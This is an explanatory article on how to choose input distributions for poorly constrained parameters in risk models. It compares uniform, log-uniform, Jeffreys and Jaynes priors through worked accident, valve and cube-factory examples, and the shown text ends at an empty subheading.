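# Choosing input distributions for poorly constrained risk parameters

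## What an input distribution is, and when evidence leaves it open

A quantitative risk model takes facts about the world as numbers, called parameters, and calculates a number that somebody needs for a decision, such as how often a dike will fail or how many people a pollutant will make ill. Analysts rarely know all the parameters exactly, so instead of a single best guess they often give the model an input distribution, which is a probability distribution over the values that an uncertain parameter might have. In the Monte Carlo method, a computer draws one value at random for each parameter, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of outputs.

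Choosing a distribution is fairly routine for many parameters because measurements exist. Others are poorly constrained, meaning that the evidence is too thin to establish even their order of magnitude. The model still needs distributions for these parameters, so an analyst has to choose them with little evidence.

*Representation of Analysis Results Involving Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Helton, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) uses a textbook problem about a coastal dike faced with heavy blocks. The dike fails if the force of the waves pushing the blocks off exceeds the forces holding them on. The formula for predicting failure uses the density and thickness of the blocks, the slope of the face, the height and steepness of the waves, and a correction factor for the formula's own inaccuracy. For some of these inputs, the problem gives only a range, with no information about which values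 within it are more likely. For example, the blocks are between 0.68 and 0.72 metres thick, and the correction factor is between 3.0 and 5.2.

### Variability and lack of knowledge

The waves and the correction factor are uncertain in different ways. The year's highest waves vary from one year to the next, and would still vary if engineers knew everything about the local weather statistics, whereas the correction factor has a single value that nobody knows.

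The first kind is variability and the second is lack of knowledge. In the technical literature they are usually called "aleatory", from the Latin for dice, and "epistemic", from the Greek for knowledge. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) gives a practical test for telling them apart. Further study can sometimes reduce lack of knowledge, but it can only describe variability better. For example, weighing more people gives a better estimate of how much body weight varies, but doesn't make it vary less.

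Randomness and lack of knowledge often occur together. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, explains in its training slides that analysts treat the events that start an accident as random, occurring at some average rate much as radioactive atoms decay, but do not know that rate precisely.

Helton and colleagues separated random variation from lack of knowledge by nesting one set of random draws inside another. In the outer set, they chose values for the eight quantities that were fixed but unknown. They drew 10,000 combinations at random, then added all 256 combinations of the quantities' lowest and highest values, which random draws would have missed. For each of the 10,256 combinations, they simulated ten million sets of wave conditions. Each combination therefore has its own yearly probability of failure, and the spread among these probabilities comes entirely from lack of knowledge.

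It is not always clear whether an uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic. A difference between two test results, for example, may reflect real variation between components or an unknown feature of the test. *Robustness of Decision Insights Under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* examines nuclear safety models in which the right label for many parameters is ambiguous, and warns that conclusions drawn from such models will probably not hold in general if the parameters are relabelled.

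The distributions discussed here express lack of knowledge. Each probability is a degree of belief about a quantity that has one fixed, true value, so nobody can check it by counting how often each value occurs.

### Density, quantiles, median and mean

Analysts usually draw a distribution as a density, a curve over the possible values. The area under the curve between any two values is the probability that the parameter lies between them. The height of the curve at a point shows how concentrated the probability is around that point, but it is not itself a probability.

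A quantile, or percentile, is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. If the 95th percentile of a failure rate is 150, the rate has a 95 percent probability of being below 150. The median is the 50th percentile, with half the probability on either side. The mean is an average in which every value counts in proportion to its probability, so even a small probability of an extreme value can shift the mean a long way.

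The median and the mean are equal for a symmetric distribution such as the normal bell curve, but they differ, sometimes greatly, for a skewed one. In *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Britton, Al Hassan and Ring work through the case of a component whose failure rate has a median of 50 failures per million hours. They use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve and the rate itself has a long right tail. If the 95th percentile is 150, three times the median, the mean is 62.5. If the analyst is less sure and the 95th percentile rises to 450, the median is still 50, but the mean rises to 122, and about three quarters of the probability lies below it. The mean nearly doubles without any new evidence that the component is worse, because the added uncertainty extends the distribution further above the median than below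 it.

This matters because decisions often depend on the mean. In a deliberately crude example, the yearly probability of some accident has a 90 percent chance of being 1 in a million and a 10 percent chance of being 1 in a hundred. The median is 1 in a million, but the probability that an accident happens next year is the mean, about 1 in a thousand, and almost all of that comes from the less likely value. Anyone who reports only the median understates next year's risk by a factor of about a thousand.

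The mean is not enough for every purpose, though. If the yearly probability of an accident is treated as exactly 1 in a thousand, the chance of at least one accident in the next thousand years is 63 percent. If the two possibilities are kept separate, the chance is only 10 percent, because there is a 90 percent chance that the danger is tiny in every one of those years. The practical reason for keeping lack of knowledge apart from variability is that the same ignorance applies to all the years together, so it does not average out over time as the luck of individual years does.

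### When no data arrive to correct the choice

In Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts with a prior distribution, which expresses belief before seeing the data, and combines it with the data to get a posterior distribution. Statisticians have long argued over how to choose the prior, but in much of ordinary statistics the choice matters less than one might expect. With enough data, sensible analysts who start with very different priors reach similar posteriors.

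Here is a small worked case. Two engineers want to know the probability that a certain valve will fail when an operator uses it. The first begins by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The second packs most of the probability close to zero, with a mean of 1 percent. (For these particular starting distributions, the first engineer's mean after testing is the number of failures plus 1, divided by the number of tests plus 2; the second engineer divides by the number of tests plus 100.)

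| Evidence from tests | First engineer's mean | Second engineer's mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1% |
| 10 tests, no failures | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 tests, 1,000 failures | 10.0% | 9.9% |

By the bottom row the starting distributions have almost stopped mattering. In the middle row the engineers still differ by a factor of nine.

Input distributions in a risk model are often never updated with observations. Gosling and O'Hagan, in *Understanding the Uncertainty in the Biospheric Carbon Flux for England and Wales*, define uncertainty analysis as finding the distribution of a computer program's output, given uncertainty about its true inputs. This calculation runs from inputs to output, with no step that uses observations to correct a badly chosen input distribution. If two analysts begin with means of 50 percent and 1 percent for the same input, the difference carries through to the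 output.

The same document can need distributions for both purposes. The MUCM toolkit's *Definition of Term*, an entry in an online handbook on complex computer models, distinguishes prior distributions for the settings of an emulator (a fast statistical stand-in for a slow simulation) from distributions for the inputs of the simulation itself. Runs of the simulation provide data about the emulator's settings but not about the simulation's inputs, because running a model with a block thickness of 0.70 metres does not show how thick the real blocks are.

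Collecting more data is sometimes the right answer. But Britton and colleagues point out that very reliable components made in small numbers, as in spaceflight, do not build up enough operating time or failures for classical statistics to give useful bounds. Engineers also cannot measure a failure rate directly, as they can a length. They infer it from failures, similar parts, or expert judgment.

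The probabilities of rare accidents are even harder to constrain. If a plant's yearly accident probability is 1 in a million, it has a 99.995 percent chance of running for fifty years without an accident. At 1 in ten thousand, the chance is 99.5 percent, so fifty years without an accident barely helps to distinguish two values that differ by a factor of a hundred. At 1 in a hundred, the chance is about 61 percent, so the same record is weak evidence against the highest values and not nearly enough to rule them out.

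Maddalena and McKone (2002), in *Developing and Evaluating Distributions for Probabilistic Human Exposure Assessments*, observe that building a distribution from limited or imperfect data can become highly subjective, and that it becomes less so as the amount of data grows. But they also note that a large data set may concern the wrong population, and that several differently shaped curves may fit the same data well enough. In the latter case, they say, the quality of the fit seldom decides between the curves, and the choice depends on some mixture of theory, convention and convenience.

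### Scale, endpoints and shape

Suppose an analyst knows only that the yearly probability of an accident lies between 1 in a million and 1 in a hundred, a range of four orders of magnitude. There is almost no accident record, and no theory favours one part of the range over another. If one accident would do $10 billion of damage, the expected loss is $10,000 a year at the bottom of the range and $100 million a year at the top. The analyst has to give the model a distribution for this probability, but the evidence doesn't settle which one.

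One option is to assign no distribution within the range. Helton and colleagues did this in one of their analyses of a dike. They passed only the ranges through the model and got a set of possible failure probabilities, and they note that nothing more can be said about that set. This method assumes nothing beyond the ranges, and some of the dike's ranges are narrow, such as 0.68 to 0.72 metres for its blocks. For the accident, however, it gives an answer between $10,000 and $100 million, which is too wide to help set a safety budget. To get a distribution of outputs, the analyst has to put probability inside the range, which means adding something the range does not contain.

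Choosing an input distribution involves three decisions, and the first is the scale on which to spread the probability. The analyst could spread it evenly over the accident probability, over the logarithm of that probability, so that each factor of ten gets equal weight, or over the average time between accidents, which ranges from a hundred years to a million. These scales all describe the same unknown quantity, but a distribution that is even on one is very uneven on the others. It is not obvious which scale an analyst with no evidence should use.

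The analyst must also set the endpoints, the lowest and highest values given any probability. Physical limits sometimes determine them. EPA gives the example of an absorption coefficient, which must lie between 0 and 1, so a lognormal distribution, which has no upper limit, would be unreasonable. But no physical law sets the lower end of the accident range at 1 in a million. Someone chose that number, and 1 in ten million might have seemed just as sensible.

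The last decision is the distribution's shape between the endpoints, which can be flat, peaked in the middle, or skewed to one side. A known mechanism can help with this choice. For example, EPA considers the lognormal a natural candidate when a quantity is the product of many independent factors. Without a mechanism or good data, the agency lets analysts use simple shapes for rough screening, to find which inputs most influence the output, and acknowledges that even this is controversial.

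EPA also suggests, as a rule of thumb for where to focus effort, that the range of a model's output generally depends more on the ranges of the inputs than on their shapes. This is plausible, but it applies only to the output's range. According to the same guidance, assumptions about the inputs can strongly affect the shape of the output distribution, and the mean depends on that shape. For the accident, the best and worst cases remain $10,000 and $100 million however the analyst distributes probability between them, but the expected yearly loss can fall almost anywhere in between.

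## Uniform and log-uniform ranges

An analyst who has only a lowest and a highest plausible value for a parameter usually picks one of two distributions. The uniform distribution gives equal probability to intervals of equal width, so under a uniform distribution from 0 to 100, the parameter is as likely to lie between 10 and 20 as between 80 and 90. The log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio. Under a log-uniform distribution from 1 to 100, the parameter is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, because each interval spans a factor of ten.

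For a wide range, the choice between a uniform and a log-uniform distribution can change the answer by more than anything else the analyst enters, though software can make it look minor. In the simulation program GoldSim, the user enters a minimum and a maximum and can tick a box marked "Log" to switch from uniform to log-uniform, according to the manual page *Uniform Distribution*.

### The formulas

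A uniform distribution with lower endpoint *a* and upper endpoint *b* has constant density 1/(*b* − *a*) over the range, so the probability of any interval within it is the interval's share of the range's length. The median and the mean are both the midpoint, (*a* + *b*)/2.

The log-uniform density on a range from *a* to *b* is 1/(*x* ln(*b*/*a*)) at a value *x*, where ln is the natural logarithm. A value ten times larger has a tenth of the density. But the interval from 10 to 100 is ten times as long as the interval from 1 to 10, so the two intervals have equal probability. The probability between any two values *c* and *d* is ln(*d*/*c*)/ln(*b*/*a*), which is the interval's share of the range on a logarithmic scale. The median is √(*ab*), the midpoint of the range on that scale. The mean is (*b* − *a*)/ln(*b*/*a*), which always exceeds the median.

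A plot of the log-uniform density can mislead because the density is always highest at the lower endpoint. *Log Uniform Law*, a manual page for the French atomic energy commission's Uranie software, gives the minimum as the mode, the value with the highest density. Yet *Log-Uniform Distribution*, a page for the Python library SciPy, describes 0.1, 1 and 10 as "all equally likely" under a log-uniform from 0.1 to 10, even though the density at 0.1 is a hundred times the density at 10. SciPy's description makes sense for bands of equal ratio, since the parameter is as likely to lie within 1 percent of 0.2 as within 1 percent of 5. If the bands instead have equal width, the parameter is more likely to lie in the lower one.

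### The accident on both scales

Consider again the $10 billion accident, with a yearly probability between 1 in a million (0.000001) and 1 in a hundred (0.01).

With a uniform distribution, the median and the mean are both 0.0050005, or about 1 in 200. The interval above 0.001 has a length of 0.009 out of a total of 0.009999, so it gets 90 percent of the probability.

A log-uniform distribution from 0.000001 to 0.01 has a median of √(0.000001 × 0.01) = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Its mean is 0.009999/ln(10,000), or about 0.0011. The range covers four factors of ten, and the interval from 0.001 to 0.01 is one of them, so that interval has 25 percent of the probability.

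| | Uniform | Log-uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 25% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 25% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 90% | 25% |
| Median | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| Mean | 0.005 | 0.0011 |
| Expected yearly loss | $50 million | $10.9 million |

The medians differ by a factor of 50, but the means differ by only a factor of 4.6 because the highest factor of ten in the range accounts for most of both means. Under the log-uniform distribution, that part of the range has only a quarter of the probability but contributes 90 percent of the mean.

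Suppose a safety system costing $20 million a year would prevent the accident entirely. If the plant's owners compare that cost with the expected loss, they will buy the system under the uniform distribution and reject it under the log-uniform, even though the evidence about the accident is the same in both cases.

### What each distribution asserts

A uniform distribution whose lower endpoint is far below its upper one puts about 90 percent of its probability between a tenth of the upper endpoint and the upper endpoint itself. In this case, an analyst who chooses a uniform claims to be 90 percent sure that the accident probability is above 1 in a thousand, and 99 percent sure that it is above 1 in ten thousand. Few people who enter two endpoints mean to claim that, and they often choose a uniform because it seems to favour nothing.

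Astone and D'Agostini (1999), in *Inferring the intensity of Poisson processes*, discuss the same problem for gravitational wave bursts, whose arrival rate on Earth was unknown. They show that a uniform distribution over the rate makes a rate between 1 and 10 a month ten times as likely as one between 0.1 and 1, and a rate between 10 and 100 ten times as likely again. They conclude that this distribution, taken literally, is "hardly ever reasonable".

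They then show how the uniform distribution affects a result. A detector runs for a month and records no events. Starting from this distribution, the physicists can calculate a 95 percent probability that the true rate is below 3 bursts a month, and they would happily publish that. But the same calculation gives a 99 percent probability that the rate is above 0.01 a month, or about one burst every eight years. Astone and D'Agostini expect that the physicists would be uncomfortable announcing this. The 99 percent figure comes from the uniform distribution, because a month without events can't justify such confidence that bursts arrive at least this often.

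A log-uniform distribution also requires assumptions. For the accident, it makes a probability between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 exactly as likely as one between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, which an engineer may well dispute. Its density also drops abruptly to zero at each endpoint. Astone and D'Agostini doubt that any physicist's beliefs match either distribution exactly. They think a physicist is more likely to have a rough idea of the order of magnitude, and they represent that idea with a lognormal distribution, which concentrates the probability within a few factors of ten and tails off on both sides.

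They illustrate this with three hypothetical physicists, whose lognormal priors have medians of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 bursts a day. All three see the same data, 38 events where chance alone would produce about 20. The probability that the rate is at least 0.01 a day rises from 0.003 to 0.9 percent for the sceptic, from 2.3 to 50 percent for the hesitant physicist, and from 50 to 85 percent for the optimist. Even with a fairly striking excess of events, each physicist's conclusion still depends largely on the order of magnitude they started from.

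### An expert who thinks in powers of ten

A uniform distribution can also misrepresent the view of someone who does have an opinion. Vose Software's help page *Modeling opinion of a variable that covers several orders of magnitude* describes a hypothetical expert who thinks that a gram of meat could contain anywhere from 1 to 10,000 units of bacteria, and that around 100 is as likely as around 1,000.

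If the analyst enters a uniform distribution from 1 to 10,000, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles are about 2,500, 5,000 and 7,500. The expert would probably have put them at about 10, 100 and 1,000. Under the uniform distribution, the chance that the gram contains fewer than 100 units is only about 1 percent, while the expert thinks it is about even.

This range is the accident range multiplied by a million, so the same proportions apply. The mean is about 5,000 units per gram under the uniform distribution and about 1,090 under the log-uniform distribution. If a regulator rejected meat with more than 1,000 units per gram, a sample would have a 90 percent chance of failing under the uniform and a 25 percent chance under the log-uniform.

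Vose Software suggests that the mismatch arises because the expert is subconsciously estimating the exponent, choosing among 10 to the power 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. To correct for this, the analyst can draw the exponent from a uniform distribution between 0 and 4 and raise 10 to that power, which is one way to sample from a log-uniform distribution. If the expert adds that the most likely number is around 500, the analyst can instead draw the exponent from a distribution that peaks at 2.7, because 10 to the power 2.7 is about 500.

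The suggestion about the expert's subconscious is plausible, though Vose Software offers no experiment to support it. The company also recommends a check that works whether or not the suggestion is true. The analyst compares a few percentiles of the model with the values the expert would expect and, if they differ radically, builds the distribution from the expert's cumulative probabilities instead. An analyst with no expert to consult can compare the percentiles with their own expectations. For example, an analyst who would put the median accident probability at about 1 in 10,000 should not use a uniform distribution with a median of 1 in 200.

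### Which quantities suit which scale

Statisticians distinguish location parameters, such as a position, from scale parameters, such as a rate or a size. *Bayesian analysis of exoplanet and binary orbits* (2012) gives the usual criterion for each. The distribution of a location parameter should keep the same form when every value is shifted by the same amount, which leads to the uniform. The distribution of a positive scale parameter should keep the same form when every value is multiplied by the same factor, which leads to the log-uniform. Whether someone who knows nothing about a parameter must accept these requirements is a philosophical question, but the distinction is useful in practice.

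A uniform distribution is natural for the location of a leak along a pipeline. The zero point is wherever the surveyor began measuring, so it doesn't matter that one spot's reading of 200 metres is twice another's reading of 100. A uniform distribution is also natural for an angle, such as the direction in which a dropped pencil points.

A log-uniform distribution is usually a more natural starting point than a uniform one for rates, costs and the amount of computing a task needs, provided the range is wide. For these quantities, zero means none of the quantity, and ratios matter more than absolute differences. If a project might cost anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion, an extra $1 million doubles the lowest figure but hardly changes the highest, so it would be odd to give every million-dollar step the same probability, as a uniform distribution does.

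When the range is narrow, the choice barely matters. The dike's blocks, between 0.68 and 0.72 metres thick, have a mean thickness of 0.7000 metres under a uniform and 0.6998 under a log-uniform, a difference of a fifth of a millimetre. The gap widens as the ratio between the endpoints grows:

| Highest value ÷ lowest value | Uniform median ÷ log-uniform median | Uniform mean ÷ log-uniform mean |
|---|---|---|
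| 2 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 6.9 |

A convention in physics fits this pattern. Arina (2013), in *Bayesian analysis of multiple direct detection experiments*, a review of searches for dark matter, describes it as using a uniform distribution when the general order of magnitude is known and a log-uniform distribution when it is not. Advice in astronomy is similar. *On the shape of the mass-function of dense clumps* (2013), about gas clouds, prefers equal probability per factor of ten for scale parameters, and *Asteroseismology* (2014), about the vibrations of stars, recommends it mainly for ranges that span several orders of magnitude.

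Both of these works call the log-uniform a "Jeffreys prior". *Optimal prior for Bayesian inference in a constrained parameter space* (2017) objects to this usage because a true Jeffreys prior is calculated from the statistical model for the data. This calculation gives a log-uniform for some parameters, such as the spread of a normal distribution, but not for all.

*Another Look at Confidence Intervals* (2014) makes an exception to the convention. It uses a uniform over all non-negative rates for experiments that count rare particle events, while acknowledging that another choice might change the numerical limits. Astone and D'Agostini argue that this can be sensible because people who build a detector generally expect the rate to be one it can measure. For a search with a background of one event a month, they tried a uniform from 0 to 30, a triangle sloping down to 30, and half of a bell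 curve, and got practically the same results from all three. Researchers in that situation have some idea of the order of magnitude, which is the convention's condition for using a uniform.

It isn't always clear which kind of parameter one has. Hergt, Handley and colleagues (2021) note in *Bayesian evidence for the tensor-to-scalar ratio r and neutrino masses m_ν* that this doubt is common for positive quantities that are very small but still unmeasured. One of their examples is the tensor-to-scalar ratio, which describes how much of the disturbance in the early universe took the form of gravitational waves. Satellite data suggest only that it is below roughly 0.06. When they gave the ratio a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, a simpler theory that sets it to zero was favored by about 20 to 1 over the theory that includes it. Switching to a log-uniform distribution made the two theories about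 equally likely.

The result depends on the scale because the uniform puts 94 percent of its probability above 0.06, where the theory fits the data badly, and those bad predictions count against the theory. A log-uniform from 0.00001 to 1 puts only about 24 percent there. The satellite data were the same each time, so the 20 to 1 result, reported alone, would have reflected the choice of scale as much as the evidence.

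### Ranges that include zero

A log-uniform distribution can't include zero, because it gives every factor of ten the same probability and there are infinitely many factors of ten between any positive number and zero, so the total probability would be infinite. The analyst has to choose a positive lower bound, often with little to guide the choice, and the result may depend on it. *Optimal prior for Bayesian inference in a constrained parameter space* adds that a log-uniform distribution can put a very large weight on values so small that no data could distinguish them from zero.

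According to Hergt and colleagues, researchers often prefer a uniform distribution because it can start at zero and so include every small value. But it gives very small values little probability. A uniform distribution from 0 to 0.01 for the accident's probability gives only a 0.01 percent chance that the value is below 1 in a million.

*Bayesian analysis of exoplanet and binary orbits* describes a compromise distribution that is nearly uniform below a chosen value, called the knee, and nearly log-uniform above it. Its density is proportional to 1/(*x* + *k*), where *k* is the knee. For an accident probability between 0 and 0.01 with a knee at 1 in a million, the distribution puts 7.5 percent of its weight below the knee and 25 percent above 1 in a thousand, and its mean is about 0.0011. The analyst still has to choose the knee, just as they would have to choose a floor for a log-uniform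 distribution.

These curves are all densities, so they assign no probability to any single value, including zero. If the accident might be physically impossible, the analyst should assign that possibility a separate probability and spread the rest over the positive values. With a 20 percent chance that the accident cannot happen, and the original log-uniform distribution for the other 80 percent, the expected loss falls from $10.9 million to $8.7 million a year.

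## Arguments from ignorance: indifference and invariance

An analyst can judge a uniform or log-uniform distribution by whether its consequences are believable. A more ambitious approach derives the distribution from the ignorance itself. If an analyst knows nothing about a parameter except what kind of quantity it is, perhaps only one distribution describes that state of knowledge. Two analysts with the same evidence would then arrive at the same distribution, and neither would have to defend a choice of scale.

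### The principle of indifference

The oldest of these arguments is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to prefer one over another. Laplace defined probability as the share of favourable cases among "equally possible" ones, meaning cases about which we are equally uncertain (Norton, 2008, *Ignorance and Indifference*). According to Vose Software's *Uninformed priors*, he also proposed that priors for public policy should treat all allowable values as equally likely. Keynes gave the principle its present name in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) and immediately warned that it could lead to contradictions.

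Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, separates Keynes's version into a claim about treating possibilities alike and a claim about probability. An analyst who wants a uniform distribution for a continuous parameter also needs a claim about which possibilities to compare. The full argument is:

1. The evidence gives no reason to favour one value of the parameter over another.
2. An analyst should treat possibilities alike if the evidence does not distinguish them.
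3. Treating possibilities alike means giving them equal probabilities.
4. The possibilities to compare are intervals of equal width on the parameter's usual scale.

The principle of indifference assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favor any of them. The principle is hard to dispute, and most of the difficulty is in deciding which possibilities to compare. One of Keynes's examples is a book whose cover nobody has seen. There is no more reason to think the cover is red than not red, so the probability of red is 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 for black and 1/2 for blue, and the three probabilities add up to 3/2, which is impossible for mutually exclusive colors.

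One repair is to divide the possibilities as finely as possible before counting them. This works for a die, which has six faces, but not for a continuous range, where any interval can be divided further.

Keynes tried to restrict the principle of indifference to suitable alternatives, and he thought equal segments of a line qualified. Ramsey (1922), in *Mr Keynes on Probability*, replied with the example of a substance whose density lies between 1 and 3. Dividing this range into equal segments gives a probability of 1/2 that the density is between 1 and 2. But the substance's specific volume, which is 1 divided by its density, lies between 1/3 and 1, and dividing that range into equal segments is just as legitimate. A density between 1 and 2 means a specific volume between 1/2 and 1, which is three quarters of the range, so this division gives a probability of 3/4.

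### The cube factory

In *Indifference*, the philosopher van Fraassen uses a simpler case. A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and nothing else is known about its output. He asks for the probability that a cube has an edge of 1 cm or less.

| Quantity given a uniform distribution | Full range | Range for edges up to 1 cm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 0 to 2 cm | 0 to 1 cm | 1/2 |
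| Area of a face | 0 to 4 cm² | 0 to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 0 to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

A cube's edge length determines its volume, and vice versa. All three rows therefore describe the same cubes and the same ignorance, but their answers differ by a factor of four.

A common response is that the question is incomplete until somebody says which quantity has the uniform distribution. Van Fraassen points out that this response gives up the principle of indifference, because the principle was meant to supply an answer when that information was missing.

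The problem is much worse when a range covers several orders of magnitude. The yearly probability of the $10 billion accident is between 1 in a million and 1 in a hundred, and a uniform distribution over that range gives an expected loss of $50 million a year. An equally ignorant analyst could instead use a uniform distribution over the average time between accidents, which is between 100 and 1,000,000 years. The chance that the yearly probability exceeds 1 in a thousand then falls from 90 percent to 0.09 percent, and the expected loss falls to about $92,000 a year.

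Lecture notes from Duke University describe this kind of inconsistency as a major criticism that R. A. Fisher and others made of Bayesian statistics in the early twentieth century. The notes credit Harold Jeffreys with reviving the subject mid-century.

### Ignorance of the unit

In *Prior Probabilities*, the physicist Jaynes (1968) applied the idea of indifference to whole problems instead of individual outcomes. His basic requirement is that people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities. He considers two observers who want to estimate the rate of a random event but whose watches run at different speeds. In the version below, one analyst measures the rate per year and the other uses a different unit of time.

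1. The first analyst gives the yearly rate *x* a density *f*(*x*). The second works with *y* = *cx* and gives it a density *g*(*y*). If the second analyst counts events per century, *c* is 100.
2. Both are describing the same rate, so a small interval must have the same probability in either unit. An interval of width d*x* in the first unit has width *c* d*x* in the second. Therefore *f*(*x*) = *c* *g*(*cx*). This is only a conversion, and it holds for any distribution.
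3. Each analyst knows only that the quantity is a rate. Jaynes takes this to mean that they have the same information, so they must use the same function, and *g* = *f*.
4. Combining these gives *f*(*x*) = *c* *f*(*cx*) for every positive *c*.
5. Setting *x* = 1 gives *f*(*c*) = *f*(1)/*c*. Since *c* can be any positive number, the density must be a constant divided by *x*.

Truncating this density at two positive endpoints gives the log-uniform distribution. A uniform density fails the fourth step, because a constant cannot equal *c* times itself unless *c* is 1.

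The log-uniform distribution also removes the conflict in van Fraassen's cube factory, as long as the range excludes zero. The factory makes cubes with edges between 1 and 3 cm, and the problem is to find the probability that an edge is below 2 cm. Uniform distributions over edge, area and volume give 50, 37.5 and 27 percent. A log-uniform gives 63 percent for all three, because squaring or cubing the edge multiplies all logarithmic distances by the same constant and leaves their ratios unchanged. In the accident example, a log-uniform gives an expected loss of $10.9 million a year whether the analyst applies it to the yearly probability or to the time between accidents.

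### The Jeffreys prior is a different rule

A true Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which is derived from the statistical model for the data. The Fisher information measures how sharply the data can be expected to distinguish a parameter value from nearby values. It is the average squared slope, with respect to the parameter, of the logarithm of the data's probability.

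Taking the square root makes the probabilities independent of how the analyst expresses the parameter. If the analyst switches from a parameter θ to a function φ of it, the Fisher information is multiplied by (dθ/dφ)². Its square root is therefore multiplied by |dθ/dφ|, just as a probability density is.

For a rate λ estimated by counting events over a fixed time *t*, the number of events *n* follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ*t*. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to λ is *n*/λ − *t*, and the average of its square is *t*/λ. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of this average, so it is proportional to 1/√λ rather than 1/λ. For a probability of failure per demand, θ, the same calculation gives a prior proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which also differs from 1/θ.

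In the accident example, if the analyst treats the yearly probability as a Poisson rate λ, which is nearly the same for values this small, and uses a density proportional to 1/√λ between the same endpoints, the rate has a 69 percent chance of being above 1 in a thousand. The expected loss is then $33.7 million a year, so the owners would buy the $20 million safety system that they would reject under the log-uniform.

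The Jeffreys prior also depends on the plan for collecting data. If engineers wait for a fixed number of events and record how long that takes, the Fisher information is proportional to 1/λ², and the prior becomes 1/λ, even though the unknown rate is the same. In a risk model that will never receive any data on the rate, it is hard to see which plan should determine the prior.

Jaynes's own method gives yet another density for a probability per demand. He imagines people with conflicting beliefs about θ who all receive the same new evidence. By Bayes' theorem, the evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Jaynes calls the group completely ignorant if the distribution of their beliefs is the same afterwards. This requires equal probability for equal intervals of the log odds, so the density is proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)).

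Here are the three densities applied to a valve with an unknown failure probability:

| Starting density | Mean after 10 tests, no failures | Mean after 10 tests, 1 failure |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| Jeffreys, 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) | 4.5% | 13.6% |
| Jaynes, 1/(θ(1 − θ)) | None, because the total is still infinite | 10.0% |

Jaynes justified putting so much weight near 0 and 1 with the example of a chemist who finds an unlabelled jar. If one small sample dissolves in water, the chemist will infer that the rest will too, whereas a uniform prior gives the next sample only a 2/3 chance of dissolving. Jaynes concluded that a uniform prior suits someone who already knows that both outcomes are physically possible, while his own density suits someone who does not even know that. Engineers know that valves can both work and fail, so if they knew nothing more, they would have to start with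 the uniform prior, whose mean failure probability is 50 percent. In practice they know much more, but an argument from ignorance cannot include that knowledge.

### Is the analyst ignorant of the scale?

The derivation of 1/*x* depends on the two analysts having the same information, which Norton denies. If one measures a time in minutes and the other in seconds, both know that the number of minutes will be a sixtieth of the number of seconds. Their situations are therefore not perfectly symmetric, and Jaynes must also judge that the difference is too small to matter.

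Norton is right about the logic, but knowing that a minute has 60 seconds gives no information about how long the unknown time is. A more serious problem is that analysts usually know something about the size of the quantity. *Uninformed priors* gives the example of a uniform distribution from 0 to 10 kilograms, which becomes a uniform distribution from 0 to 10,000 grams without contradiction, because the endpoint changes with the unit. Jaynes rules this out by requiring the analyst working in kilograms and the analyst working in grams to use the same function with the same numbers. That requirement makes sense only for someone who has no particular size in mind, which excludes an analyst who has already written down "between 1 in a million and 1 in a hundred per year".

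Jaynes accepted part of this. He wrote that no earthly problem stays equivalent when its scale changes from an atom to a galaxy, and that the argument holds only within the range over which the analyst is ignorant. For the accident, this would mean that the engineers find each factor of ten between the endpoints equally plausible. They may, but someone would have to ask them, because this is a claim about their views on accidents.

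### Bertrand's chords

The invariance argument has had one well-known success, in a geometry problem that Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. The problem is to find the probability that a straight line drawn at random across a circle forms a chord longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/2 if the chord's distance from the centre has a uniform distribution, 1/3 if its two ends are spread evenly around the circumference, and 1/4 if its midpoint is spread evenly over the circle's area. Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed.

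Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, disagreed. The question does not give the circle's exact size or position, so he argued that any definite answer must stay the same when the circle is slightly resized or moved. Chords whose ends are spread evenly around one circle are not spread evenly around a smaller circle inside it, which rules out 1/3. The answer of 1/4 stays the same when the circle is resized but not when it is moved, which leaves only 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague then tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle from a standing position, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses matched his prediction closely.

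The blog post *failures and uses of Jaynes' principle of transformation groups* (2015) discusses a reply by Drory, who argues that Jaynes's condition about the circle's position assumes a particular way of throwing the straws. Someone could instead throw darts first and then stick the straws onto them. Jaynes allowed that a precise machine could produce any pattern of chords, but claimed that a person without great skill would produce the pattern he derived.

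This seems a fair account of why the experiment worked, but it offers little help with risk models. Jaynes could toss straws repeatedly and count the results, whereas an unknown accident rate has one fixed value, and a straw thrower's imprecision is no evidence of what that value is.

### Why this transformation and not another?

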